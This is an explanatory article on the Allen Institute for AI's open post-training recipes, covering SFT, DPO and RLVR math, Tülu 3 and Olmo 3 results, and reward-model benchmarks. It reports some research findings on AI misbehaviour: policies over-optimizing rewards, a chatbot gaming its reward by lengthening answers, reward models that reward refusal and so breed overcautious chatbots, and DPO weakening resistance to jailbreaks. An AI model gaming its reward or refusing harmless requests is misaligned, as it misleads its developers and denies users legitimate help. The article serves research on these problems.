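# Jacob Morrison and the Ai2 post-training team on why open preference-tuning recipes matter for alignment research

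## What Morrison and the Ai2 team claim, and the training methods involved

Developers build a chatbot by first training a language model to predict text, then training it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. Researchers call the second phase post-training. It includes much of the practical work on alignment, the effort to make a model behave as people intend. A recipe is the full set of data, code, settings and order of steps needed to repeat a training run. Most leading developers keep their recipes secret. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit in Seattle, publishes its own, and its researchers argue that outsiders cannot study alignment methods properly without access to recipes.

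Jacob Morrison, one of those researchers, took a bachelor's degree in computer science and a master's in computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and worked as a software engineer at Tableau and Google. In early 2024, as a predoctoral researcher at Ai2, he wrote on his website that he was "a strong supporter of open science", that he had started and led Ai2's public policy efforts, and that he had served on the City of Seattle's advisory group on generative AI. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the paper on Ai2's language models of late 2025, lists him as a core contributor affiliated with both Ai2 and the University of Washington. His profile on the model-sharing site Hugging Face (*Jacob Morrison*) still showed Ai2 among his organizations in 2026. It is unclear whether he still runs the policy work.

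Few of the arguments for open recipes are in Morrison's own words. The remark about open science is his. So, apparently, is a list of five research benefits of open models, which David Atkinson published in a law article, thanking Morrison for identifying them. The rest comes from papers that Morrison wrote with six to more than sixty other people, or from Nathan Lambert, a colleague who says he pulled one of the main projects together and who left Ai2 in 2026. Morrison may not share all of Lambert's opinions.

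### How post-training works

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects prompts with example answers and trains the model to give each token (a word or piece of a word) in the example answer a higher probability, given the prompt and the preceding tokens. In *Tülu 3*, the paper on a family of post-trained models with a public recipe, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) used 939,344 prompts at this stage. SFT trains the model to imitate examples, so it provides no information about which of two passable answers is better.

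Preference data fill that gap. Each record holds a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. People can choose between the answers, but the Tülu 3 team used a language model instead, known as an LLM judge. The team drew four answers to each prompt from a pool of models and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate each from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and the team picked the rejected one at random from those that scored lower. Some answers came from the Tülu model itself after SFT, which makes those pairs on-policy data. Any values the pairs carry therefore largely reflect how GPT-4o interpreted the four written criteria.

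A reward model turns such pairs into a score. Its makers copy a language model, swap the final layer for one that outputs a single number, and train the copy on the pairs. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, the paper on a test for reward models that Morrison also co-wrote, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

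$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of that probability. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one,

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{\,r(x,y_r) - r(x,y_c)}\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal scores give a loss of log 2, or 0.693. A lead of one point for the preferred answer brings it down to 0.313. Only the difference counts: add 100 to every score for a prompt and the loss stays the same, so a single reward means nothing until one compares it with the reward for another answer.

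In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model under training, which researchers call the policy, writes answers of its own. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy toward answers with higher scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

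Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. The penalty matters because a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment. A policy that drifts far enough can raise its score while its answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimization.

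Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed in 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

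$Z(x)$ is a normalizing constant that depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from the reward of another answer to the same prompt. Write $\Delta(y)$ for the log-ratio in that formula, which is the change in an answer's log-probability since DPO began. Put the difference between the two rewards into the reward-model loss and the DPO loss comes out:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

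With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss before training is 0.693, because the policy and the starting model are identical and both log-ratios are zero. If training then raises the log-probability of the preferred answer by 5 (making it about 148 times as likely) and lowers that of the rejected answer by 3 (making it about a twentieth as likely), the margin is 0.1 × (5 + 3) = 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.371. The loss depends only on the margin, so it would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred answer had dropped by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 10, although the model would then be less likely to give either answer than before training.

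The Tülu 3 team settled on a variant that divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its answer, to counter the tendency of human and machine judges to favor long answers. In the example, if the preferred answer has 50 tokens and the rejected one 30, the per-token changes are +0.1 and −0.1. The margin is then only $0.2\beta$, so $\beta$ must be 4 to bring it back to 0.8. Someone repeating the work therefore needs to know the exact form of the loss as well as the value of $\beta$.

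Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that the Tülu 3 team coined, keeps the RLHF objective and replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The team set $\alpha$ to 10. For mathematics, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known solution. For instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs", it tests the constraint. The training set had 29,946 prompts, about half of them mathematics, and an answer that ran on without finishing received a penalty of −10. RLVR does without a learned judge wherever a right answer exists. It offers no direct way to reward honesty or tact, because nobody can write a program that checks for them, and this is one reason preference tuning remains in the recipe. Tülu 3 uses SFT first,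 then DPO, then RLVR.

### What each released part lets an outsider do

Lambert and colleagues open the Tülu 3 paper by complaining that post-training data and recipes matter most but are also "the portion with the least transparency". They note that on November 20, 2024, none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where the public votes between pairs of answers, had publicly available post-training data. Ai2, by contrast, releases data, code, reward models and checkpoints, and each supports a different claim about what outsiders can learn. The team makes these claims across several papers.

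**Open data let outsiders trace a behavior to training examples.** If a Tülu 3 model refuses a harmless request, anyone can search the 110,983 safety and non-compliance prompts in the published SFT mix, about 12 percent of the total, for similar requests. Ettinger and colleagues extend the claim to all of training. They write that because Olmo 3's pretraining data are also public, researchers can trace the model's written-out reasoning back to the original text. However, an example that resembles a behavior may not have caused it, and finding out requires removing the example and training again.

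**Code lets researchers rerun training with one change, an experiment called an ablation.** A written description often lacks the detail needed to do this. The Tülu 3 team found that its SFT models did not perform like models it had trained with other software, largely because of how Transformers, a widely used library, averaged the loss. In a batch of two answers, one of 10 tokens and one of 990, the short answer carries 1 percent of the weight if the software processes them together and counts every token equally. It carries half if the software processes them one at a time and then averages the two averages. A list of datasets and learning rates would not show which method was used, so an outsider who changed the data and saw a different result could mistake the effect of the averaging for an effect of the data.

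**Reward models let the team inspect what training rewards.** In *RewardBench*, Lambert and colleagues call RLHF "a necessary but opaque tool" and write that evaluating reward models is an opportunity to understand "which values are embedded in them". Their test presents a prompt with two answers, one better for a reason a person has verified, and counts how often the reward model scores the better answer higher. Guessing yields 50 percent. Some of the pairs bear on values fairly directly. In one set of 250, the prompt contains an alarming word but is harmless, and the better answer helps. In another set of 154, the prompt should be refused. A reward model that does well on the second set but badly on the first is rewarding refusal itself, and a developer who uses it to train a chatbot can expect the chatbot to be overcautious.

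It is less certain how much this inspection reveals about the finished chatbot. In *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor that Morrison also co-wrote, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) concede that better evaluation of reward models has not brought matching gains when developers use those models, and that simpler methods such as DPO reportedly work better in many cases. Tülu 3's final models, for example, got their preferences through DPO, and the team used the reward model it released to initialize an auxiliary network that estimates future reward in the RLVR stage. Researchers can recover what DPO rewarded only from the ratio in the formula above, which requires the model's weights from before and after DPO. For the same reason, the RewardBench team could score DPO-trained models only where it had access to the reference model. So for a recipe built on DPO, the claim about reward models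 depends on developers releasing both checkpoints.

**Checkpoints show at which stage of training a behavior appeared.** A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training. The Tülu 3 team released one after SFT, one after DPO and one after RLVR, at sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Anyone can put the same questions to all three copies and see where the answers change. The 8-billion-parameter model's average on six safety tests, for instance, fell from 93.1 after SFT to 87.2 after DPO and 85.5 after RLVR. Someone with only the final model would see 85.5 and have no reason to suspect a decline. Pretraining checkpoints are much more frequent. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on Ai2's first open language model, lists more than 500 of them at intervals of 1,000 steps, along with tools that show which data the model saw at each step. Ai2 was not the first to release checkpoints. In *Introducing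 Olmicro*, the announcement of Ai2's newest suite of small models, Wiggers (2026) recounts that researchers have used the checkpoints of Pythia, a 2023 model family, to study how models memorize text and develop new abilities.

Knowing which training stage produced a change narrows down the possible causes but doesn't identify the right one. A change between the SFT and DPO checkpoints could come from the prompts, the judge's ratings, the loss or the value of $\beta$. The main argument for releasing the whole recipe is that researchers need the data and code, as well as the checkpoints, to tell these causes apart.

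### What open weights leave out

In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture to an AI safety course at Harvard, Lambert (2026) distinguishes three kinds of models: those available only through an API, a channel for sending requests to a company's servers; open-weight models, which anyone can download and run; and open-source models, which come with training data and code. Researchers at Ai2 usually call the last group fully open.

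| What an outsider can do | API-only (Claude, GPT) | Open-weight (Llama, Qwen) | Fully open (Olmo, Pythia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put questions to the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keep the same version for years | No, the company decides | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the model's internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Train it further | Within the company's limits | Yes | Yes |
| Compare stages of training | No | Only if the developer posts earlier copies | Yes |
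| Search the training data | No | No | Yes |
| Rerun training with one change | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |

Some releases do not fit a single column. Lambert places Nvidia's Nemotron models partway, since the company publishes much, but not all, of the data behind them. Tülu 3 is also mixed, because its public post-training recipe starts from Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose pretraining data are not public. The open-weight Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters has no public base model, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, so nobody outside Alibaba can compare it with what it was before post-training.

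*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on Ai2's second generation of models, describes open-weight models as only the final products of complex pipelines, and insufficient by themselves for many kinds of research into how models behave. In the Olmo 3 paper, Ettinger and colleagues make a more specific argument about RLVR. They write that the leading experiments with this method all started from open-weight models with undisclosed pretraining data. If those data contained the test questions, a problem called contamination, then reinforcement learning may do little more than bring out answers that the model had already memorized. A spurious reward, one unrelated to correctness, can then raise test scores as much as a true one, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the reward had taught the model to reason.

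This seems the most persuasive argument in the team's papers, because it concerns whether published findings are true, not just researchers' convenience. A researcher who has only a model's weights can suspect contamination but has no good way to rule it out. Ettinger and colleagues therefore released Dolci RL-Zero, a set of RLVR prompts from which they had removed overlaps with Olmo 3's earlier training data, so that others could measure the effect of the reward on a model with a known training history.

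### Recipes as infrastructure, and a former insider's doubts

Lambert argues for publishing all this partly because public recipes let many researchers ask very specific questions about training, and Ai2 could never answer all the interesting ones itself. In *Farewell Ai2*, his Interconnects post on leaving the institute, he writes that he sees "the best Ai2 work as research infrastructure". His evidence is anecdotal. On a visit to a leading university, he heard many graduate students say that they were building on Olmo. He also ties the argument loosely to safety. The post lists shortsightedness in the study of frontier safety among the risks that an open ecosystem could reduce, and his Harvard slides give safety and long-term innovation together as reasons for more openness.

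Ai2 has taken a similar position. Ai2 (2025) urged the White House science office to fund an open ecosystem of AI research, and "Who gets to understand AI?", published in July 2026, presents fully open models as essential to independent scrutiny. Morrison had earlier led the institute's policy work, but Ai2 issued both statements in its own name.

The closest thing to an argument of Morrison's own appears in Atkinson's *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (2025), a paper largely hostile to the open-source AI movement. Atkinson argues that open generative AI should face the same legal and ethical standards as closed generative AI, and he uses Ai2 as a main example. He discloses that he was in-house counsel there from June 2023 to January 2025. Before discussing copyright and privacy, he gives five reasons why a researcher might prefer running an open model locally to using a company's API, and he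 credits Morrison with identifying them.

A local model stays the same, while a company can change its model without warning. Atkinson's example is the update that made ChatGPT overly flattering, which OpenAI later rolled back. No company can withdraw a local model in the middle of a long study. Test questions stay private, so no developer can train on them and spoil the test. Further training is cheap, and the company sets no limits on it. Researchers can also look inside the model to see which artificial neurons respond to which inputs, which Atkinson considers perhaps the greatest of the five advantages.

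These are good reasons, but they all apply to open-weight models. Someone who downloads Qwen gets a stable, private, adjustable model with visible internals, but no training data. The list that Atkinson attributes to Morrison therefore supports open weights over APIs, while the case for open recipes depends on the papers Morrison co-wrote. Atkinson makes part of that case himself. He observes that without the data, researchers can only emulate a system by building something that functions similarly, not replicate it. He adds that even the data may not be enough, since an exact copy also requires the random numbers from which training began.

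Atkinson is skeptical about what transparency achieves. Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, has said that AI makers will not regain public trust until people can understand how models produce their outputs, which requires open data. Atkinson replies that few people understand electricity or car engines, yet everyone uses them. This is a fair objection to the claim about trust, but it doesn't address the claim about research, since engineers did need to understand engines.

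His proposal for a legal safe harbor is a more serious challenge. It would cover nonprofit institutions that mainly do research, release their work for non-commercial use only, and restrict access to verified researchers at nonprofit universities or people working under their direction. A verified researcher could still search the data, rerun the code, score the reward model and compare the checkpoints, so all four claims about what outsiders can learn would still hold for that researcher. But the restrictions would weaken Lambert's argument, which relies on large numbers of people asking questions that Ai2 did not foresee. They would exclude independent researchers and companies, some of whom would have asked such questions.

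## What the team's own experiments and benchmarks showed

Tülu 3 is the team's main controlled experiment on post-training. Lambert and colleagues trained models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters from Llama 3.1, scored them after every stage, and reran parts of the recipe with one thing changed. The scores for the two smaller models date from November 2024, and those for the largest came later. Newer models have since outscored all three, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing versions of the recipe.

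### Prompts and supervised fine-tuning

The team started from about 23.3 million prompts, some from public datasets and some synthetic. To keep the synthetic ones varied, it had a language model write problems from the perspectives of roughly 250,000 briefly described characters, such as a machine learning researcher.

The team then searched the prompts for leaked test questions. It counted a question as leaked if runs of eight tokens shared with the prompts covered more than half of the question's tokens. If a dataset overlapped with more than 2 percent of any test, the team dropped it or deleted the matching prompts. NuminaMath-TIR, a public set of mathematics problems, lost 11.3 percent of its prompts this way. Average scores fell slightly after the cleaning, as expected if leaked questions had been inflating them. The method misses paraphrased questions. The team also tried matching by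 meaning, but could not distinguish paraphrases from questions that were only similar.

After SFT, the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model averaged 60.1 over twelve tests, against 48.3 for an 8B model trained on the data from Tülu 2, the previous version. The team then removed one kind of data at a time. Without the safety prompts, the average on six safety tests fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while every other score stayed within two points. Lambert and colleagues conclude that safety data are largely "orthogonal" to the rest, meaning that a developer can add them with little harm to other skills. Removing WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, lowered the score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general chat, from 12.4 to 7.5, but raised the safety average to 95.2.

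The table shows the models' scores through the remaining stages. The 8B average after SFT is 60.6 here because the paper gives two sets of scores for two of the tests. The 405B average covers a slightly different group of tests.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 8B | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 |
| Average, 70B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| Average, 405B | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
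| General chat (AlpacaEval 2), 8B | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), 8B | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH), 8B | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval), 8B | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| Coding (HumanEval), 8B | 86.2 | 83.9 | 83.9 |
| Refusing "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, 8B | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |

### Preference tuning

DPO used 271,409 preference pairs for the 8B model and 334,302 for the 70B model. It raised both models' averages by about four points and nearly tripled the 8B model's chat score. It also accounts for most of the decline in safety after SFT. The 8B model became much worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model out of refusing, but it did not become more permissive across the board. Between SFT and the final model, its score slipped only from 98.4 to 94.7 on HarmBench, which consists of plainly harmful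 requests, and rose from 90.4 to 93.3 on XSTest, which mixes unsafe prompts with harmless ones that look unsafe.

One possible cause is the judge's instructions. GPT-4o rated the answers on four criteria, and none of them directly rewards declining a harmful request. This is only a guess, but someone could use the public data and code to test it by adding such a criterion, rating the answers again and rerunning DPO.

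To test on-policy preference data, the team kept the prompts fixed and varied which models wrote the answers. Average results after DPO were better when some answers came from the Tülu SFT model than when all came from other models. But only 19,444 pairs in the final 8B mix, about 7 percent of the total, come from the set labeled on-policy.

Adding new prompts helped more than adding new pairs for existing prompts. The team took about 64,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with four answers to each prompt, and built sets of 64,000, 180,000 and 383,000 pairs from the same answers. The largest set performed about as well as the smallest, and scores on three tests fell slightly as prompt duplication increased. Performance improved when the team increased the number of distinct prompts instead. The number of preference pairs in a dataset is therefore hard to interpret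 without the number of distinct prompts.

The team's experiments showed that DPO took less compute than PPO at Ai2, but they did not establish that it is the better method. Starting from an early SFT model that averaged 55.7, ordinary DPO scored 55.2 and two PPO runs scored 54.5 and 55.5. Length-normalized DPO, the variant the team adopted, reached 57.3, but it scored only 46.8 with a different $\beta$ and three passes through the data instead of one. Changing these settings therefore moved the score by more than ten points, while the best DPO and PPO runs differed by 1.8. In a later comparison on the same prompts, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took about 28 hours on two machines, against 4 hours on one. The team had trained the reward model only once, without tuning it, and acknowledges that more tuning might well have improved PPO.

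### Verifiable rewards and over-optimization

RLVR had a small effect on average scores and a larger one on the skills it trained. At 8B, it added 3.3 points on GSM8K, 1.7 on MATH and 1.3 on IFEval. At 70B, the GSM8K score was already 93.5 and did not change. For the 405B model, the team used only MATH problems and stopped after 75 steps because it ran out of computing time. DPO had lowered that model's MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, but RLVR still raised it to 67.3.

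The team also tried adding a reward model's score to the reward from the program's check. Using the check alone gave better results on GSM8K, and the combined reward made the average over all tests more erratic. The reward model's score apparently added noise to a reward that was already accurate.

An accurate reward did not prevent over-optimization. The team trained on GSM8K with KL penalties from 0.1 down to 0.001. As the penalty weakened, the model drifted further from its starting point and its average score across all the tests usually fell, in some runs sharply, though in one set of runs the model that drifted furthest had the best average. Some 8B runs reached 89.4 on GSM8K and 84.8 on IFEval, both higher than the released model, but tended to do worse on other tests. The reward was based on whether the model's answers were correct, and it did not protect abilities it did not measure.

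Almost none of this is visible in a finished model. The checkpoints from each stage show the fall in safety, but not the findings on duplicated prompts, PPO and reward-model scores, which come from experimental models outside the main SFT, DPO and RLVR sequence. They also don't show what the team tried and abandoned. Online DPO, in which the model keeps writing new pairs of answers for a reward model to rank, brought little or no gain on GSM8K and lowered MATH. Rejection sampling, which trains the model on the best of several answers, gained too little for its cost. Without the published results, an outside researcher would have to pay to repeat these experiments.

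### What Olmo 3 added

The record of Tülu 3 has a large gap because the pretraining data for Llama 3.1, its base model, is secret. Olmo 3, released in November 2025 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, fills that gap by using Ai2's own base model. Ettinger and colleagues trained it on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens that included long documents. They published the exact mix for each step and the larger pools it came from, including 9 trillion tokens for the first step. They also published samples of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for people with less computing power.

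The post-training data, called Dolci, come in separate SFT, DPO and reinforcement-learning sets for two kinds of model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The preference data for Instruct include multi-turn conversations and pairs adjusted to favor shorter answers. For Think, the team looked for pairs whose answers contrasted usefully, and it reports that DPO improved reasoning beyond SFT alone. A third branch, RL-Zero, applies RLVR directly to the base model.

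Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and examples of written-out reasoning in the middle step of Olmo 3's base training to prepare the model for post-training. Comparing the base model with the SFT model could therefore credit SFT with too little, because the base model had already practiced some of the same skills. Researchers can investigate where a behavior began in Olmo 3 by examining the earlier data and checkpoints from before that step, but they have no way to do this with Llama 3.1.

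### The reward-model benchmarks

Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 let researchers study a whole recipe, while RewardBench tests the reward model on its own, using pairs of better and worse answers. Lambert and colleagues built it because hardly anyone had evaluated reward models directly. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts in four categories, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), which introduced a competing benchmark called PPE. Chat contains ordinary requests, many of them from existing chatbot tests. Chat Hard includes pairs designed to mislead, Reasoning includes correct and buggy versions of the same code, and Safety covers requests that a model should refuse and others that it should not.

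By 2025 the best reward models scored so high on the original RewardBench that it no longer separated them well. Reusing prompts from chatbot tests was also a problem, because any correlation between reward model scores and chatbot results on those tests might come from the shared prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore took about 70 percent of the prompts in RewardBench 2 from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, and checked the set for overlap with twenty widely used tests. Except in a group called Ties, each of the 1,865 prompts has one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing yields 25 percent instead of 50.

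| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model should score highest |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | The answer without factual errors |
| Precise instructions | 160 | The answer that obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | The correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | The answer that appropriately declines |
| Focus | 495 | The answer that stays on the question |
| Ties | 102 | Any correct answer, with little preference among them |

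Ties covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score red and green above any wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between red and green. Otherwise, training would teach the chatbot to favor one correct answer for no good reason.

The safety domain is narrower than its counterpart in RewardBench. Malik and colleagues describe each item as having one answer that declines and three that comply. A reward model that always favored refusal could therefore do well on it, but would do poorly on the harmless prompts in RewardBench.

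Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new test than on the first RewardBench. The best of them averaged 84.1 overall but only 66.3 on following precise instructions. Scores on the two tests were also less closely correlated for other developers' models than for the team's own. The team suspects that some developers had, in effect, tuned their models to the older test.

### Why a high score can still give a poor training signal

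Malik and colleagues checked their benchmark against two uses of reward models. The simpler use is best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The team used Tülu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, then had each of 113 reward models pick among them. The reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they picked.

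The team ran PPO on the same SFT model with each of 17 reward models, five of which appear in the table. The SFT model averaged 54.1 before PPO. The last two columns average different groups of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
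| Tülu 3 8B, final | Tülu and Skywork | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, with preferences flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score picked the best answers but barely improved the chatbot. One that scored 23 points lower improved it by six points. Low benchmark scores did identify useless reward models, but above about 50, the score barely predicted the result of PPO. The result depended more on whether the reward model descended from the same model as the chatbot and whether its preference data covered the prompts used in PPO. RewardBench and other accuracy benchmarks had the same limitation.

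Part of the explanation is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while during PPO the reward model scores new answers that the chatbot writes as it trains. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor answers from the model they were built on. Accuracy also measures only whether the better answer scores higher. A reward model that scores a good answer 0.51 and a bad one 0.50 is as accurate as one that scores them 1 and 0, but it gives the chatbot a much weaker training signal.

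Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, add that some mistakes in a reward do no harm and some even help. They study the rate at which training raises an answer's logit, the raw number from which a model computes the answer's probability. In their simplest case the rate is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward, and $V$ the average reward of the model's answers. Suppose a chatbot gives an excellent answer (reward 1) 5 percent of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 45 percent of the time and a bad one (0) the rest of the time. $V$ is then 0.32. The push toward the mediocre answer is 0.45 × 0.28 = 0.126, and the push toward the excellent one only 0.05 × 0.68 = 0.034. Training at first favors mediocrity because the chatbot produces it so often. Now let the reward model wrongly give the mediocre answer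 0. $V$ drops to 0.05, the push toward the excellent answer rises to 0.0475, and the mediocre answer starts to lose ground. A ranking test would count this as an error, although it speeds up learning.

The theory assumes a single prompt and a much simpler model than a real chatbot. Shang and colleagues' new measures, which weight errors by the harm they do, usually correlated better with the results of RLHF on Llama, OLMo and Qwen models than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak.

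Other groups have found the same gap in practice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that among the top reward models of 2024, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse chatbots after training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which covers a family of reasoning models, found that RewardBench scores generally tracked quality, but a higher score did not necessarily mean a better chatbot. Training with its 7-billion-parameter reward model raised rewards largely by making answers longer, while training with a 72-billion-parameter one kept length stable. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models scored similarly on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Rewards rose steadily in training with both, but one chatbot kept improving while the other's performance collapsed.

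*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) criticizes RewardBench 2 and other benchmarks for relying on indirect tests of chatbot quality, and reports a much higher correlation for its own benchmark. That result may hold for personalization, the paper's subject, but Malik and colleagues point out that such correlations depend on which tests researchers choose to predict.

The team's practical advice supports the case for open recipes more directly than the benchmark scores do. They tell developers to take the recipe for the top reward model on the leaderboard and train a new one on their own model, rather than download the existing one. Developers can't follow that advice if the reward model's creators published only its weights.

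### Limits of testing one's own recipe

Developers can compare versions of their recipe more closely than anyone else because they have every run. But they also choose the tests, and months of keeping whatever raises the scores may fit the recipe to those tests. The Tülu 3 team set aside seven further tests and did not look at the results until development was over. The gains from post-training mostly held up on these tests. The 8B model's score across five skills rose from 29.9 after SFT to 32.4 at the end of post-training, and the 70B model's rose from 41.0 to 44.4.

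Tülu 3 beat Meta's own post-trained Llama 3.1 on the tests used in development, by 65.1 to 62.9 at 8B and 76.2 to 74.1 at 70B, but lost on the unseen tests, by 34.2 to 36.4 and 47.2 to 51.3. The reversal is hard to interpret because Meta's training data are secret and Meta may have already seen some of those tests. Tests of precise instruction-following gave a clearer sign of possible overfitting. One of them, IFEval, uses 25 kinds of constraint, and the team trained on the same kinds. The final 8B model scored 82.4 on it, but only 24.3 on a new test with 52 other constraints. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct dropped almost as far, from 80.6 to 26.1. The new constraints may simply be harder, but Lambert and colleagues think that models in general have overfitted to IFEval.

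Random seeds and checkpoint selection also affect the scores. Three SFT runs of the 70B model that differed only in their random seed averaged 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and the team kept the best. That 2.6-point spread is about 70% as large as the 3.6-point gain from DPO. At 8B, five seeds fell within 0.3 points of each other, so the small differences between SFT datasets at that size are easier to trust. The team also picked the final 8B checkpoint for its results on MATH and IFEval, which probably inflates the reported gains on those two tests a little.

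For alignment, the most serious gap is that the team had no unseen safety test. Two of its six safety tests come from the same projects as two of its safety training sets, and all six tests use a classifier from one of those projects, WildGuard, to detect refusals. This overlap may partly explain why the team's model scored 85.5 on safety and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 75.2. The fall in the safety score between SFT and the final model is harder to explain that way, since every checkpoint was scored with the same tests and classifier.

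## What outside researchers did with the released data and checkpoints

The Tülu 3 paper recorded a fall in safety during preference tuning but did not explain it. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally, used Ai2's data to look for the cause. Their paper, *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026), describes a way to inspect a preference dataset and predict what DPO will teach a model before running it. Most of the experiments used Dolci, the set of about 260,000 preference pairs behind Olmo 3. Goodfire has a commercial interest in the results, since its plain-language post on the work, *Predictive Data Debugging*, says the company is building the method into Silico, its platform for model developers.

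### Predicting what preference pairs will teach

The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a combination of features. This one had about 65,000 features, with about 128 active on a typical token. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept, such as declining a request or drawing a table. The main version of the method has four steps.

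1. Bhalla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci's SFT data, then trained the autoencoder on that model's activity as it read ordinary text and chat logs.
2. They ran every Dolci preference pair through the model and recorded which features were active in the preferred answer and which in the rejected one.
3. They sorted features that tend to be active together into 814 clusters, and sorted pairs with similar subject matter into 512 groups. The grouping ignored which answer in a pair was the preferred one. Otherwise the next step would only have rediscovered how they had formed the groups.
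4. For each group and each cluster, they calculated how much more often the features appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset.

Suppose a cluster of ten features represents refusal. In one pair, one of the ten appears only in the preferred answer and six appear only in the rejected answer, so the pair scores (1 − 6)/10 = −0.5. If the pairs in a group about fictional crimes average −0.3 and all other pairs average 0.02, the difference is −0.32, and the method predicts that DPO will teach the model to refuse less on that subject. Subtracting the average of the other pairs matters because preferred answers may be longer throughout the dataset and so contain more features of every kind.

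The team discarded results that pointed in opposite directions in two halves of the data. A language model then labeled the groups so that a person could browse them.

Bhalla and colleagues checked the predictions by running DPO and measuring which features became more or less common in the model's answers to Dolci prompts after training. The predictions accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the measured changes (R² = 0.9). A second version of the method groups preference pairs by the features of the prompt, which reveals narrower behaviors. It was less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because many of the groups each cover only about 0.1 percent of the data.

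An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but the test prompts came from the dataset that produced the predictions, so the result doesn't show how well the method would predict answers to requests unlike those in Dolci. And because the method predicts changes in features, a person still has to work out what those changes would look like in a conversation.

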